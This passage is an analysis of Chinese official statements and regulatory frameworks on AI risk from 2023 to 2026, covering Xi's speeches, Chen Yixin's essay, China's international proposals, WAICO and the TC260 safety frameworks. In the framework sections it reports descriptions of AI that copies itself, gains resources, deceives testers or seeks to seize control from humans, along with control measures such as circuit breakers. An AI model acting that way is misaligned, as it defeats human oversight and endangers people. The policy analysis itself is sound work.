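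### The Five-Year Plan and technology "out of control"

In October 2025, the Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations address AI risk in two places. After a passage on using AI throughout the economy, they call for stronger AI governance through laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical principles. The national security section lists AI alongside data, biology, nuclear matters, outer space and other emerging fields in which the state should build up its security capabilities. Neither passage mentions a specific catastrophic risk.

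Xi went further on 30 January 2026, at a study session on "future industries", meaning technologies still far from maturity. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy texts, notes in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) that such sessions can signal which subjects the leadership thinks important. The Party's theory journal *Qiushi* later printed the full speech, and the newsletter Sinocism translated it into English as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026).

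In his fifth and last point, on governance, Xi asked for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to deal in advance with "new types of risk". His first example was *jishu shikong* (技术失控), technology out of control, and the others were ethical failures and the misuse of data. He wanted policy that would both give the industries room and manage them well.

The speech was about new technologies in general, so an escaped laboratory organism would count as technology out of control, as would an AI system. Xi also spoke a good deal about ignorance among officials. He told leading cadres to study frontier science, and warned that those who do not follow technological change are like the blind men in the fable who each feel one part of an elephant. This is some evidence that official ignorance was one reason he thought governance might fall behind.

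Older language also remained in use. In June 2026 the *People's Daily* called AI a "key variable" for national security and supported this by citing Xi's instruction at the 2018 study session to assess and prevent AI's potential risks. New phrases in Chinese official language tend to be added to the old ones without replacing them.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. The audience included foreign heads of state and the UN Secretary-General. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, ranks the speech among Xi's most significant public interventions on AI.

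Risk was the second of Xi's four points, after openness and innovation and before cultural diversity and global governance. He said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity", and that governments should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and keep AI "always under human control". Most of this had precedents. The list of monitoring, warning and response repeats his January speech almost word for word, and the line on human control goes back to 2021.

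Near the end, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to "guard against loss of control" (防范失控) must be improved. Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January the same word, *shikong*, had referred to technology of every kind.

Whether a reader finds the phrase depends on the version:

| Version of the speech | "Inherent and secondary risks" | "Always under human control" | "Loss of control" |
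|---|---|---|---|
| Full Chinese text | Yes (内生和衍生风险) | Yes | Yes (防范失控) |
| Full official English text | Yes | Yes | Yes ("forestall loss of control") |
| Foreign Ministry's English summary | Yes | Yes | No |
| ECNS, short English report | No | Yes | No |

State media, including the *Global Times*, published the official English text in full (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). The shorter account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits the passage on loss of control but includes part of the closing paragraph that follows it. *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), from ECNS, a state news agency's English site, also omits the passage. An analyst who relied on either would conclude that Xi had said nothing new about runaway AI.

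The ministry's summary for foreigners omits the phrase on loss of control, which suggests that whoever condensed the speech did not consider the phrase its main news. There is no need to suspect a cover-up, because the summary also drops the "trusted tool" sentence and a comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and Xinhua quoted the phrase in a commentary for Chinese readers two days after the speech.

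The official English also differs from the Chinese in emphasis. In the Chinese, Xi says that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). The translators wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which drops the equal weight given to development. In the same passage, they rendered the old formula "safe, reliable, and controllable" as "safe, secure and controllable", using two English words for *anquan* and none for "reliable". They did not always strengthen the language of caution, since "take seriously" is milder than Xi's Chinese phrase, which asks for a high degree of attention. But someone who cited only the English would overestimate how far Xi put safety ahead of development.

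Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks the position of the risk passage is revealing because leaders' speeches used to put safety at the bottom or mention it briefly alongside other governance topics. The January speech fits her description, since governance was the last of its five points. She adds that Xi had given AI safety more substance at a national science conference a few days before. She explains the shift by saying that Chinese models had come close to the frontier, which made the risks less remote and gave China a reason to show foreigners that it shared their worries. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

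Part of the difference must come from the occasion. Xi was opening a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", where audiences expect to hear about risk, while the January session was about building industries. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China points out that Xi's first point encouraged open source, which complicates the speech because nobody can recall a powerful model once its developer has published it. Schaefer interprets Xi's encouragement as a decision to keep open models for now, despite the safety concerns, because the world's reliance on them serves China.

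Xi ended the risk passage, right after the sentence on human control, by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026) calls this a veiled jab at the American ban on advanced chip exports. So in the most detailed public statement on AI risk that Xi is known to have made, he raised the danger from AI and the grievance against Washington as part of the same topic. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a speaker can move from keeping machines safe to treating countries' security equally while using the same word.

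### What are "inherent and secondary risks"?

The Chinese word for "inherent", *neisheng* (内生), means arising from within. An inherent risk would come from the technology itself, for example from a model whose decisions nobody can explain. The word for "secondary", *yansheng* (衍生), means derived. Secondary risks, such as fraud or unemployment, would result from people using AI. Xi gave no examples of either kind of risk.

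Arcesati takes this distinction as a hint that Xi may worry about design flaws in models and about systems that behave unpredictably. She doubts that it shows concern about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. She thinks neither the speech nor other policy signals make such a concern clear. She points to an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal, which seems to use "human control" in a wider sense that includes preserving people's judgement and power. In that sense, people could lose control by leaving too many decisions to machines, even if the machines worked exactly as designed.

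Xinhua's commentary helps somewhat in deciding between these readings. It explains the inherent and secondary risks as matters of "technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems". It warns that biased algorithms could widen the digital divide, that people could become trapped in narrow streams of information, and that misuse of data could violate privacy. All of these warnings would have fit in a Chinese policy document from 2021. The commentary also mentions machines that begin to "think for themselves" and the need to keep AI from going out of control and turning against human welfare, but it does not describe how that might happen.

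This supports Arcesati's doubt but doesn't settle the matter. Xinhua's reporters interpret Xi for a general readership and may have chosen familiar examples. The phrase about loss of control is hard to explain by data privacy alone. Regulators had also raised the idea 22 months before the speech, in a September 2024 framework that described AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. As with "always under human control", the leadership seems to have adopted the language of AI risk after a lower body had used it, but without the technical detail.

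### The state security minister's six risks

Two months after the Shanghai speech, Chen Yixin described the dangers much more concretely in an essay published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (《中国网信》), a government magazine. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and catches foreign spies. According to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao, Chen used the essay's title to call for building a complete safety barrier for AI and promoting its healthy and orderly development.

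Chen's essay divides the risks as follows:

| Risk | What Chen has in mind |
|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten China's political system and ideology |
| Cyberattacks | AI that finds software flaws and carries out complex attacks by itself, endangering critical infrastructure |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence services collecting data with AI; Chinese users giving sensitive data to foreign AI products |
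| Monopoly | Countries with a lead in AI restricting other countries' access to advanced technology |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability, laws that lag behind |
| Warfare | AI that finds and selects targets and supports decisions in battle |

None of the six headings is about loss of control. The fifth, which includes opaque algorithms, comes closest, but Chen's concerns there were social bias and who is responsible for automated decisions. In the other five, people cause the harm, mostly foreigners. That partly reflects his job as the minister in charge of counter-espionage. His list cannot be taken as the leadership's full view of AI. Only two months before it appeared, Xi had told an international audience to prepare for loss of control.

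On cyber risk, Chen said two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, marked a new stage in which AI attacks and defends against AI. He was responding to a real advance in capability, but he was alarmed because other countries had it. When Anthropic released Mythos earlier in the year, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. Building a Chinese equivalent looks like a safety measure if the danger is that Americans have such a model, though anyone worried about models escaping human control would consider it a second dangerous model.

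Chen's fourth risk is about export controls. He wrote that certain countries use their lead in theory, model design and computing power, "in the name of protecting national security", to blacklist companies, control technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems. He said this splits the world's AI supply chains and makes development more unequal. He did not name the United States, but Zaobao identified it as the target. Zhang had made this argument the year before, and now a ministerial-level official had included American restrictions in an official list of AI's risks. A count of the AI risks Chinese leaders mention would rise because of this item, although it is a complaint about trade policy and has nothing to do with what AI systems might do.

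He called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new track for strategic rivalry between great powers. He therefore wanted firm Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety, better early warning, and regular risk guidance for companies and government departments. He also wanted more research on chips and basic software, which counts as safety only if *anquan* includes not depending on foreigners. According to Caixin, he presented all this as a way to carry out the Five-Year Plan's instructions on modernising the national security system.

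Chen's essay came out the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an appeal to slow down frontier AI, in which he also defended the chip controls and said that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world. Chen was probably not replying to him, since magazine essays take time to prepare. The Foreign Ministry did reply on 14 September, when its spokesman called American appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, presented Beijing's warnings about AI alongside its rejection of a slowdown. The two positions are compatible if the main danger is an adversary with better AI, because slowing down would then make China less safe.

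### The first and last statements compared

The five measures of attention are rank, placement, specificity, duties and force. The series began with a Politburo text in April 2023. Chen's essay is the latest text, but he is a minister, so Xi's Shanghai speech is the fairer comparison with the Politburo's.

| Measure | Politburo, April 2023 | Xi, July 2026 | Chen, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
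| Rank | Party's top leadership group | Party leader and president | Minister |
| Placement | End of one sentence in an economic summary | Second of four points, and again near the close | Whole essay |
| Specificity | "Risks" | Misuse, loss of control, "inherent and secondary risks" | Six risks, with two American models by name |
| Duties | Pay attention to preventing risks | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with no responsible body or date | A supervision platform, early warning, regular guidance |
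| Force | Political instruction, no penalties | None by itself | None by itself |

Statements on AI risk already came from the highest level of the Party in 2023. The topic has since been given a much more prominent place, though that may partly reflect the difference between an economic meeting and an AI conference. The language also became more specific, which is harder to attribute to the setting, because Xi could have opened the conference with only the older stock phrases. He added loss of control, a concern he had already raised in broader terms with the Politburo in January, with no foreigners present.

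The 2026 texts changed official duties less than their length suggests. Xi listed four things to build, all of which he had asked for before in similar words, and assigned none of them to a particular institution. The State Council's 2017 plan described milder risks but set a 2025 deadline for being able to assess and control AI *anquan*. Xi set no deadline for being ready for the more serious danger he named in Shanghai.

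## What has China proposed to other countries?

China had been sending other governments proposals on AI for almost three years before Xi warned in Shanghai of loss of control over it. Most of the proposals cover both the dangers of AI and access to it. On the dangers, China asks for human control, testing, management graded by risk, or emergency plans. On access, it objects to monopolies, exclusive groups of countries and disrupted supply chains.

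This mixture may mean that Chinese officials are increasingly worried about AI. If so, the clauses on danger should become more precise from one text to the next. It may also mean that China wants a say in the rules and the support of developing countries. In that case, its diplomats would mention danger about as much as a foreign audience expects and put most of their detail into access and aid. Both explanations could be true.

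### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The first chip controls were a year old, and BIS had released its wider rule the day before, though it was not formally published until 25 October. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Chinese ministry's spokesperson said that AI brought major opportunities and hard-to-predict risks, and that both required a global response.

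China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It has no section on safety, and most of its proposals for controlling AI systems themselves are in one paragraph. There, China called for testing "based on AI risk levels" and for separate management of different tiers and categories of AI. It also said developers should make AI easier to explain and predict, keep it under human control at all times, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

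Elsewhere in the Initiative, China warned about dangers that come from people: use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, careless military use, theft of personal data, and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. The warning about interference is about protecting governments, including China's own, from foreign political influence. It is closer to the CAC's work on online content than to worries about AI escaping human control.

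The Initiative was more direct about access to AI. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and opposed disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It did not mention the United States or chips, but the US chip controls fit that description. It also called for equal rights to develop AI regardless of a country's size or social system, a stronger voice for developing countries, and talks within the United Nations on an institution to govern AI. The United Nations later circulated the Initiative as document A/78/565.

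China's request for explainable models is a point in favour of the first reading, because a government that only wanted approval from developing countries had little need to make it. But China gave up nothing with the paragraph on testing, which created no duty and set no date, whereas in the passage on access it asked Washington to give something up.

### What China signed at Bletchley

Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, the European Union and more than twenty other countries. The declaration came from a summit hosted by Britain, so the wording was not China's own. The signatories wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that companies developing frontier AI have a strong responsibility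 to test it. The declaration contained no complaint about monopolies or supply chains.

China had therefore signed a much stronger warning than the one in its Initiative, and without the usual grievance. The signature alone is consistent with both readings.

For more than two years after signing, China mostly did not use the same ideas in its own texts. Neither the Shanghai Declaration of 2024 nor the Action Plan of 2025 mentions catastrophic harm, biological dangers or any special responsibility of frontier developers. China therefore seems to have signed more to be included than because its views had changed.

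### More about data, less about chips

The next text came out of the World AI Conference in July 2024. Cai (2024) explains in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* that it was meant to extend the principles of the 2023 Initiative and put them into practice.

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) devotes the second of its five sections, about a quarter of the text, to safety. Most of that section covers familiar subjects. It attaches importance to AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection", and then addresses hacking, disinformation, terrorist use of AI and ethical norms. It keeps the idea of testing by risk level but lets each country set up testing according to its own conditions. It refers to "human decision-making and supervision" rather than AI that is always under human control, and only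 as a condition for using AI to prevent AI risks.

The complaint about restrictions almost disappeared from the declaration. Its drafters asked countries to "avoid technical barriers" and distribute AI infrastructure fairly, and they opposed discriminatory data training. They did not mention exclusive groups, coercive measures or supply chains. But when Premier Li Qiang opened the same conference, he called for free trade in equipment, stable supply chains and a non-discriminatory environment, according to Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024). One plausible reason is that Li was speaking only for China, while the declaration was written as "we" and had to suit foreign guests, some of whom have good relations with Washington.

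A year later, the conference issued a longer list of proposals, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Safety is the tenth of its thirteen points and takes up about an eighth of the text, but the proposals are more practical than the earlier ones. The plan calls on countries to assess risks promptly, build a system for testing AI, share information about threats and develop emergency responses. It also calls for more research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) and for ways to trace AI services that people misuse.

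The plan also proposes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, regular assessments of AI in public services, and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) treats the plan as strong support for international safety measures but doubts its practical effect. The plan came from the conference, not directly from the central government, and its drafters named no public body to carry it out.

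Mutual recognition also depends on what a safety assessment tests. Responding to the Action Plan, Colville of the China Media Project pointed out that Chinese standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write a sample set, which treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. If other countries accepted Chinese assessments, a model could pass partly because it avoids politics. The Action Plan does not define the assessments, so the clause could mean tests for dangerous abilities, political content, or both.

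The Action Plan omits the sentence about keeping AI under human control, although Li Qiang included the idea in his opening speech. It asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to let "non-sensitive technology resources" flow freely. The word "non-sensitive" implies that a government may have reason to withhold some technology. Science minister Yin Hejun also went further than the plan when he told a meeting of more than 30 countries and international organisations that technological monopolies were one of AI's major challenges.

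### Frontier models and agents in 2026

As host of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, China issued a chair's statement, which sums up a meeting without binding those who attended. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) contains fifteen points, four of them about danger.

Point seven restores the line on human control and repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response. Point eight warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asks the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently, fit their models with guardrails and deploy them safely. China had signed a similar statement at Bletchley and now included this language in a text of its own.

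Point nine covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It calls for clear limits on what agents may decide and do, a way to trace their behaviour, and alerts when something goes wrong. It also distinguishes an agent's "endogenous security capacity" from risks "derived" from its use, which looks like another translation of Xi's "inherent and secondary risks". Here the first term seems to concern how well an agent is built, and the second what happens when people use it.

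Point ten calls for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale". The same sentence is about terrorists and criminals, so the drafters may have been planning for misuse rather than for a system that escapes control. The statement does not mention loss of control, although Xi had raised it in the conference's opening speech.

Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, told Sixth Tone that he had seen more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, especially the risks from frontier models. He said many experts at the conference feared that threats were developing faster than society's defences.

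Point eight can also serve China's interests. Many of the "global leading AI enterprises" were American, so a call for prudence would slow China's rivals if they obeyed it. But the call would apply to Chinese companies too. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the conference and described it as the world's largest open-source model.

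The chair's statement discusses access in a warmer tone than the Initiative and more broadly than the Action Plan. Point twelve calls for stable supply chains and fair competition between companies from all countries. The statement also calls for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power", but drops the earlier allegation of coercion.

Commentators in China have said what the official texts do not, that export controls may harm other countries. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by a team at Fudan University, Yao (2026) argued that export controls and technology alliances may limit the choices of small and medium-sized countries and raise the cost of cooperation. In this account, the controls harm developing countries more than China. The following month, Yao interpreted the chair's statement for Xinhua in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read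 Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026) and wrote that a "closed, monopolistic trend" had begun to appear, though neither text commits the government to these views.

The CAC made a separate proposal on agents at the same conference. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes a non-binding plan for common ways to identify agents and let them communicate across companies and borders. The plan has safeguards for agents' design, deployment and operation, including cybersecurity measures, ethical requirements and clearer rules for moving data abroad. The CAC turns the complaint about monopoly into an engineering proposal for shared infrastructure that does not tie users to a single company or platform. It also proposes money, training and technical help for developing countries.

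### How the two strands changed

The lengths below are approximate word counts of the main passage on safety in each official English text.

| Text | Main safety passage | On danger | On access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 65 words, with misuse covered elsewhere | Testing by risk level, tiered management, AI always under human control | Opposes exclusive groups, monopolies, coercive measures and disrupted supply chains |
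| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Not China's text | Catastrophic harm, testing by frontier developers | No complaint |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | 270 words | Data, privacy, hacking, disinformation; testing by risk level | Avoid technical barriers |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | 155 words | Testing, threat information, emergency response, interpretability | Reduce and remove technology barriers |
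| Chair's statement, July 2026 | 210 words | Human control, frontier models, infrastructure, limits on agents, global crisis response | Stable supply chains, fair competition |
| CAC initiative on agents, July 2026 | Not counted | Safeguards from design to operation | No dependence on a single company or platform |

China's proposals on AI safety became more specific between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 China asked for testing in general. By 2025 it was asking for shared information about threats, and by 2026 it had named a type of model, a type of system and four sectors at risk. The safety passages did not grow steadily longer. The longest is from 2024, and much of it is about personal data. The move toward specifics was also uneven, since the line on human control dropped out of the conference texts for two years before it returned.

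In the conference texts, the complaint shrank after 2023 and partly returned in 2026 as a request for stable supply chains. Leaders kept making it in speeches throughout, so someone who read only the conference texts would wrongly think China had nearly dropped it.

This pattern is the best evidence for the first reading. If the drafters had mentioned danger only as a polite preface to the complaint about chips, they would have had no reason to specify how to trace an agent's behaviour. Trends abroad do not explain the pattern well either, because China's wording became more specific while Western governments, according to Yao's Fudan report, were giving safety less prominence after the Paris summit of 2025.

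The second reading is also consistent with that fact, because it is easy to lead on a subject that others have dropped. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for AI to stay under human control at all times and for major powers to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. Even vague Chinese language sounded responsible next to the US position. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that the United States would "totally reject" efforts at centralised global governance of AI.

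China's texts also offer other countries much more on development than on safety. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes an action plan from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, with measures in eight areas that include data, computing power and open-source development. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum on the conference, quotes its promise of "global public scientific goods to the Global South". She thinks such lines are not aimed at Washington and probably have more influence in countries without their own frontier AI companies.

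### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a new international body for AI on 26 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. Official media listed its three aims as cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance, and said it would tentatively be based in Shanghai. Ma invited other countries to help design it, and in September he told the UN that it could complement the UN's new forums on AI. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn, Xi said the body would promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

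By June 2026 officials were presenting it mainly as help for poorer countries. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, called it a response to the Global South's wish to bridge the digital divide. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement on 16 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). No major Western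 democracy was among the founders, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

A council of WAICO's members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The council can admit observers and create working groups. Developing Telecoms reports that countries can join without meeting conditions about their values or system of government, which makes membership easy for authoritarian states.

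China's State Council says WAICO aims for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and RCC lists promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI as one of WAICO's three objectives. The main functions that RCC lists are narrower: common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open source. The standards could cover safety, but the list does not include testing frontier models or investigating accidents. In the chair's statement, China described WAICO's work as bridging the AI divide and building countries' capacity in innovation, application and governance, without mentioning safety. A working group on dangerous models would be easy to create under the agreement, and would be much better evidence of concern about safety than the stated aims are.

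Outside observers mostly see WAICO as part of a contest for influence. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, calls it a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, but wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of allies that cooperate on AI supply chains. That may describe its present use, but China proposed WAICO months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so it cannot have originated as a response.

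WAICO therefore fits the second reading better than the texts on frontier models do. China has repeatedly called the UN the main channel for governing AI, but the institution it has built is in Shanghai, and its most definite commitments concern access and training.

### The reply to American warnings

In September 2026 several American researchers gave unusually stark public warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that people developing advanced AI seriously believed it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent.

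On 14 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed American appeals for a slowdown as fearmongering. When a reporter asked about such warnings the next day, its spokesman Guo Jiakun did not repeat the accusation. He said that AI's incredible speed made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He also said that China took AI's inherent and secondary risks seriously, and pointed to a new safety framework that Chinese authorities had released on 14 September.

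Guo then said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the UN should play the main role in making the rules. He did not endorse a slowdown or say whether he thought AI might kill everyone.

The two replies are easier to reconcile given what each was answering. Amodei's appeal included a defence of the chip controls, so accepting his argument would have meant accepting restrictions on China. Agreeing with the researchers' warnings did not require this, so Guo could agree that AI might get out of control without weakening China's position on chips. Agreement was also diplomatically attractive because President Trump had dismissed the same concerns as a scam the day before.

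Guo's wording still has some significance. Asked about extreme risk, he named the same danger that Xi had named in July, although he could have spoken only about misuse, privacy or the digital divide, as Chinese diplomats often had. He did not mention supply chains or export controls in the remarks that ETV Bharat quotes.

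## How have the regulators' safety frameworks changed from 2024 to 2026?

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that the CAC guides, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. Guo Jiakun cited the third edition on 15 September 2026, the day after it came out. Each edition lists many AI risks and suggests remedies. Some entries are very exact, whereas leaders' speeches rarely name a danger that an engineer could test for. The editions are also easier to compare than most Chinese texts on AI, because they are all the same type of document from a body of the same rank. They are limited as evidence because TC260 ranks far below the Party leadership and the frameworks aren't legally binding on companies.

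### Content rules with one unusual clause

In February 2024, before the framework's first edition, TC260 published basic requirements for generative AI services, which list what companies should check before offering a chatbot to the public. Most of the checks concern content, such as violations of "core socialist values".

One clause in the requirements, which Wasil and Durgin found, addresses long-term risks from AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons. TC260 supplied no test for this clause, so a company was unlikely to fail the requirements because its chatbot could copy itself, though it could fail because of the chatbot's political answers.

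### Who drafted the three editions

TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, calls it a "toolbox" that the committee put together with input from across the AI industry. Under the CAC's guidance, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC) organised the drafting of version 2.0, which was released on 15 September 2025. Its acknowledgements include research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's (2025) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

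Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the bodies that TC260 brought in: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology support. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports that 26 organisations took part.

None of the editions is binding, but regulators can still use them. In a state television interview that 杭州网 carried as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described version 3.0 as a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Companies therefore have a reason to follow it, although the framework itself imposes no penalties.

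| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Last entry in the list of risks | Human control heads an appendix on trustworthy AI | One of five guiding principles |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles | AI makes them easier for non-experts to build and use | AI spreads the knowledge to terrorists | Absent from the preface and principles |
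| Open-source models | Flaws pass from a base model to models built on it | Criminals can train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards; closed models have faults too |
| Deception and agents | No entry | Agents among the reasons for the update | Models that deceive testers; a section and an appendix on agents |
| Foreign export restrictions | An inherent risk of AI | Not mentioned in the main English accounts | An inherent risk of AI |

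### Loss of control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, after social discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. It describes AI that might "in the future" acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". To address ethical risks, it recommends filtering discriminatory training data, checking outputs, and giving AI systems in key sectors emergency controls. Such controls might stop a misbehaving system in a government office, but they would do little about one that had already copied itself elsewhere.

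Searching the English text for "loss of control" would miss this entry, which uses the word "uncontrollable". The search would instead find a warning that systems such as self-driving cars or diagnostic tools might fail after misuse or an attack. Counting the phrase would therefore not give an accurate count of references to the danger described in this entry.

Version 2.0 gave the subject more prominence and better remedies. Sheehan and Singer point to a new appendix on trustworthy AI, whose first principle is that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Version 2.0 also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer of it, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

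Preventing loss of control had become part of a guiding principle by the time TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in 2026. The principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for AI that is always under human control. Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai two months earlier. TC260 had described loss of control in 2024, long before Xi mentioned it in public, but this time the committee was following him, so the principle is weak evidence of what the regulators themselves were worried about.

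The preface is better evidence because it describes a mechanism. It says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help improve themselves and so speed up their own progress. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that progress might go beyond what people can foresee and control.

Version 3.0 also expands the list of threats that call for timely measures. Version 1.0 listed threats to national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights, and version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development. The same page of version 3.0 commits the drafters to studying common rules for "catastrophic risks", but still names innovation as the top priority, as version 1.0 did.

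### Weapons

The 2024 framework was already specific about weapons. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It proposed keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training sets and tracing how customers use AI systems. These measures suited the risk much better than the measures for loss of control did.

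Version 2.0, from 2025, explains more of how the danger arises. According to Sheehan and Singer, it warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to these weapons. The drafters feared that extremists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. Version 2.0 again recommends excluding weapons data from training, in nearly the same words as version 1.0, but this does not stop a model from finding the data later.

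Version 3.0, released in 2026, gives more prominence to other dangers. Its preface covers automated cyberattacks, harm that spreads from networks into the physical world, and self-improvement, but not weapons of mass destruction. Officials had not stopped discussing the subject, however. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and "AIxBio" risks, the latter meaning risks from combining AI and biology.

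Higher-level texts have covered this subject less completely than the frameworks have. Late in 2025, a government white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses. AI Safety in China notes that the white paper left out cyber misuse and the other weapons that TC260 had been listing for a year.

### Open-source models

Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so caution about open source hurts China's own industry. The open-source entry is therefore a useful test of the regulators' caution.

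Version 1.0 barely addresses the issue. Its closest entry, on model reuse, says that flaws in a foundation model (a general model on which others are built) will pass to the models derived from it. This applies to any shared model, open or closed.

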